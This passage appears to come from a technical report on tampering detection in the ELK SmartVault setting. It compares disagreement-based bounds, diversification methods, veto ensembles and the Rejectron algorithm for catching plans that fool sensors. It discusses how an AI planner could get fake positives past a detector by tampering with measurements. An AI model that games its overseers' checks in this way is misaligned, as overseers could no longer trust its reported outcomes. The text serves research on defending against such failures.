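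Having a detector abstain when it is unsure is not enough. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) gives a toy example in which one feature determines the label and another merely accompanies it in most of the training data. A model that has learned the second feature can be highly confident and wrong on inputs where the two features predict different labels.

Rosenfeld and Garg use a second classifier, which they call a critic. They train it to agree with the first one on source cases and disagree with it as much as possible on target cases. Its disagreement discrepancy is:

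discrepancy = disagreement on target cases − disagreement on source cases

If the true labels have no larger discrepancy with the first classifier than the critic has, then, apart from an allowance for sampling error:

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic

If a belief tracker makes no errors on the trusted set and its critic turns out to be the outcome tracker, the two never disagree on trusted cases but disagree on a fifth of the hard positives, so the bound is 20%. With 5,000 trusted cases, 10,000 hard positives and 99% confidence, the allowance adds about 5 percentage points. This bound is a useful warning about the belief tracker, but an outcome tracker tested with a belief tracker as its critic gets the same bound, even though its error is zero.

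The bound held almost without exception in tests on image datasets, even when accuracy fell by as much as 70%. The critics used to compute it are linear classifiers that take the first network's features or outputs as input. If the predictor doesn't represent the outcome in a form that a linear classifier can use, the critic may find no disagreement, and the bound will be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg defend their condition partly because its simplicity lets them identify a likely kind of failure in advance.

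### Worst-case and average-case standards

How much evidence a developer should demand depends on the standard they apply. Christiano and colleagues use a worst-case standard, which they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a possible situation, such as one where the predictor uses a Bayes net, and a bad detector that the method could produce in that situation. The builder can reply that the situation is inconsistent or that training would find the intended detector instead. If the reply fails, the builder needs a new method, however unlikely the situation is.

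Most rounds of the game are informal, but either side must be able to give more detail on request. A counterexample doesn't count if it fails when the breaker tries to make it precise.

Christiano and colleagues give several reasons for setting the standard so high. A method that works for AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. Clear warnings might come only when the danger is close. The game also lets researchers test ideas on simple imaginary cases without waiting for experiments. They also think it might be easier to find a method that works in the worst case than one that works in practice.

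A method meets an average-case standard if it usually works on the kinds of model that people actually train. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* acknowledges that its approach would fail under worst-case assumptions about a model's internals, and relies on those internals having some helpful structure. In the discussion below the post, one commenter calls it "totally plausible" that simply generalising from data people understand will work even for quite powerful models, but recommends preparing for the cases where it doesn't.

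Each of the five penalties in the ELK report has a counterexample, so the worst-case standard rejects them all without ranking them. A developer who must choose a detector now therefore has to judge how probable each counterexample is.

A developer can reasonably accept a method that works on most predictors, but working on most plans is not enough, because the SmartVault searches for plans that its detector accepts. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) note in *Beyond Perturbations* that an adversary who finds a single misclassified example can repeat it. On any one predictor, the method therefore has to withstand the plans that the search can find.

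The two standards can also support each other. A counterexample describes a specific way a method could fail, and experimenters can check how often that failure occurs in trained models. If it never appears in models of many sizes and kinds, the method still loses the game, but a developer has better grounds for using it.

### Training detectors to disagree

Developers can hedge by training several detectors that fit the trusted labels but give different answers on hard cases. Lee and colleagues use the example of pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. One classifier could recognise the animals and another the backgrounds, and both would fit every label. A single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier to keep.

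The DivDis method trains one network with several outputs. Each output must predict the training labels, and a penalty makes the outputs statistically independent on unlabelled target cases. Rewarding disagreement would not be enough, because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every case while using the same feature. In tests where two features always occurred together in the training data, DivDis with four target labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

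A labelled image of a cow in the desert can show whether a classifier relies on the animal or the background, but tampering detectors have no equivalent labelled example. Lee and colleagues also suggest choosing between classifiers by inspecting which parts of a training image each one uses. This might expose a detector that relies only on the cameras, but not one that uses the same evidence as a person would.

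Even the first stage requires an assumption about how often the right detectors disagree. In the untrusted diamond programs, all readings are good in about 50% of cases and the diamond is there in about 40%, so the measurement tracker and the outcome tracker disagree on about 10%. Two independent detectors with those acceptance rates would disagree on half of all cases. The DivDis penalty, which favours independent detectors, therefore counts against the pair that developers want to find.

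D-BAT, from *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains its classifiers to disagree as much as possible on unlabelled data, so it suits the diamond programs even less well. ACE requires only a minimum rate of disagreement, which may be why it beat DivDis in Daniels and colleagues' tampering tests. DivDis still did better than the simple baselines.

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that the accuracy of diversification methods dropped by up to 30 percentage points when the rate of disagreement in the unlabelled data moved away from the one that suited the method. On standard image tasks, using the second-best choice of architecture and pretraining instead of the best lowered accuracy by up to 20 percentage points.

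The best architecture also depended on the unlabelled data. With one set of unlabelled images, D-BAT reached 89% accuracy using a simple network and 57% using a ResNet. With the same labelled images but another unlabelled set, it reached 55% and 77% respectively, where guessing would have given 50%. These figures assume that somebody picks the better of the two classifiers D-BAT produces in each run, which a developer without hard labels could not do.

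Training five classifiers instead of two brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues also prove that, for *N* unlabelled cases, there can be 2*N* − 1 classifiers such that no two agree on more than half the cases and none is right about more than half.

For two hard cases that are both safe, these three classifiers are an example:

| Classifier | First case | Second case | Accuracy |
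|---|---|---|---|
| A | Safe | Gone | 50% |
| B | Gone | Safe | 50% |
| C | Gone | Gone | 0% |

The only remaining pair of answers is the correct one. Diversity alone gives no reason to expect that pair among the classifiers, so the learning method must also favour plausible rules. Likewise, the ensembles that Canavan and colleagues tried handled some competing features but did not reliably handle all of them.

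### Giving every detector a veto

When no one can settle a disagreement between detectors, developers can accept only plans that every detector approves. If one of the detectors is a perfect outcome tracker, no fake positive gets through, even if the developers don't know which detector it is.

If the developers used every rule that fits the trusted labels, and rejected a case when any rule flagged it, they would reject every hard case. As Mitchell pointed out, the rules that fit a set of examples never all agree about a new case, so at least one of them would flag each hard case.

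This example uses invented numbers for 1,000 hard positives, 900 real and 100 fake. Each row adds one detector to those above it, except the last row, which adds a whole class of detectors.

| Added detector | Cases still accepted | Fakes accepted | Real positives rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement tracker | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Tracker of an expert engineer's beliefs | 920 | 40 | 20 |
| Detector of unfamiliar mechanisms | 760 | 10 | 150 |
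| Outcome tracker | 750 | 0 | 150 |
| Rule that accepts only short plans | 300 | 0 | 600 |
| All other rules that fit the trusted labels | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The mechanism detector catches 30 more fakes but rejects 130 more real positives. Adding it is worthwhile if accepting a fake is more than about 4.3 times as bad as rejecting a real positive. Rejecting real positives can do serious harm, since a SmartVault that refuses every complicated defence may lose the diamond to an ordinary robber.

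Without hard labels, the developers see only how many cases remain accepted, and they can't use that count to tell a useful veto from a harmful one. The outcome tracker might look redundant because it removes only ten cases, while the rule about short plans removes 450 and contributes nothing.

Adding imperfect detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose there are 900 real positives and 100 fakes, and a case is accepted only if no detector rejects it. If each detector independently rejects half of the fakes and a tenth of the real positives, about one fake and 430 real positives remain after seven detectors. If 20 of the fakes are instead rejected only as often as real positives, about ten fakes remain, or 2.3% of the accepted cases. More detectors would shrink the accepted set but could not reduce the share of fakes below about 2.2%. A planner that searches for accepted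 plans may also find those fakes more often than their share suggests.

Disagreement can still serve as a warning. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) trains an ensemble to disagree with a model on some of the unlabelled cases, measures the disagreement rate on the rest, and tests whether it is higher than on data like the training set. A high rate could prompt developers to use the vault more cautiously, though they still would not know which of the disputed plans are fakes.

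### Limiting the candidates

A detector can abstain whenever the candidate rules that fit its trusted cases disagree. Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can abstain less often if developers restrict which rules are candidates. Suppose a single number describes each plan, and every candidate rule accepts one unbroken range of numbers. If the trusted cases include good plans at 2 and 7 and bad ones at 0 and 10, every candidate that fits them accepts 5 and rejects 12. These candidates disagree only about plans between a good case and a bad one, such as 8, so the detector abstains on those. If every possible rule were a candidate, the detector would also abstain on 5 and 12.

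The Rejectron algorithm first trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled cases. It then searches the permitted class for a rule that agrees with the classifier on training cases but disagrees with it on many of the unlabelled test cases. It rejects the test cases where the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. If the classifier is wrong about many of the cases still accepted, the true rule meets the search conditions, so the algorithm can't stop yet.

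This gives a guarantee even against an adversary who knows the classifier and chooses the test cases to defeat it. With *n* training cases, *n* test cases and a class of VC dimension *d*, the rate of accepted errors on test cases and the rate of rejections on ordinary training-like cases are both at most roughly:

√(*d* / *n*)

The expression leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. For *d* = 10, it gives 0.1 with 1,000 cases and 0.01 with 100,000. The algorithm needs the test cases in a batch because an adversary's repeated use of one mistake shows up only when many cases are examined together.

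The guarantee requires that the class contain the true rule. For a tampering detector, developers must find a class small enough to learn from and still be sure that it includes the outcome tracker. A class of small probes on the predictor's activations would qualify only if one of them reads the outcome correctly in both easy and hard cases.

There is also no fixed limit on how many hard cases the algorithm rejects. The bound is:

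rejection rate on test cases ≤ rejection rate on training-like cases + distance between the two distributions

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If people can follow every trusted plan and none of the hard ones, the distance is 1, and the detector can reject every hard plan and still satisfy the bound. In an experiment with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower case and tested it on a mixture of lower and upper case. A related algorithm kept accuracy high by rejecting mostly capitals. A tampering detector that did the same would reject unfamiliar plans, including the ingenious defences developers wanted the SmartVault for.
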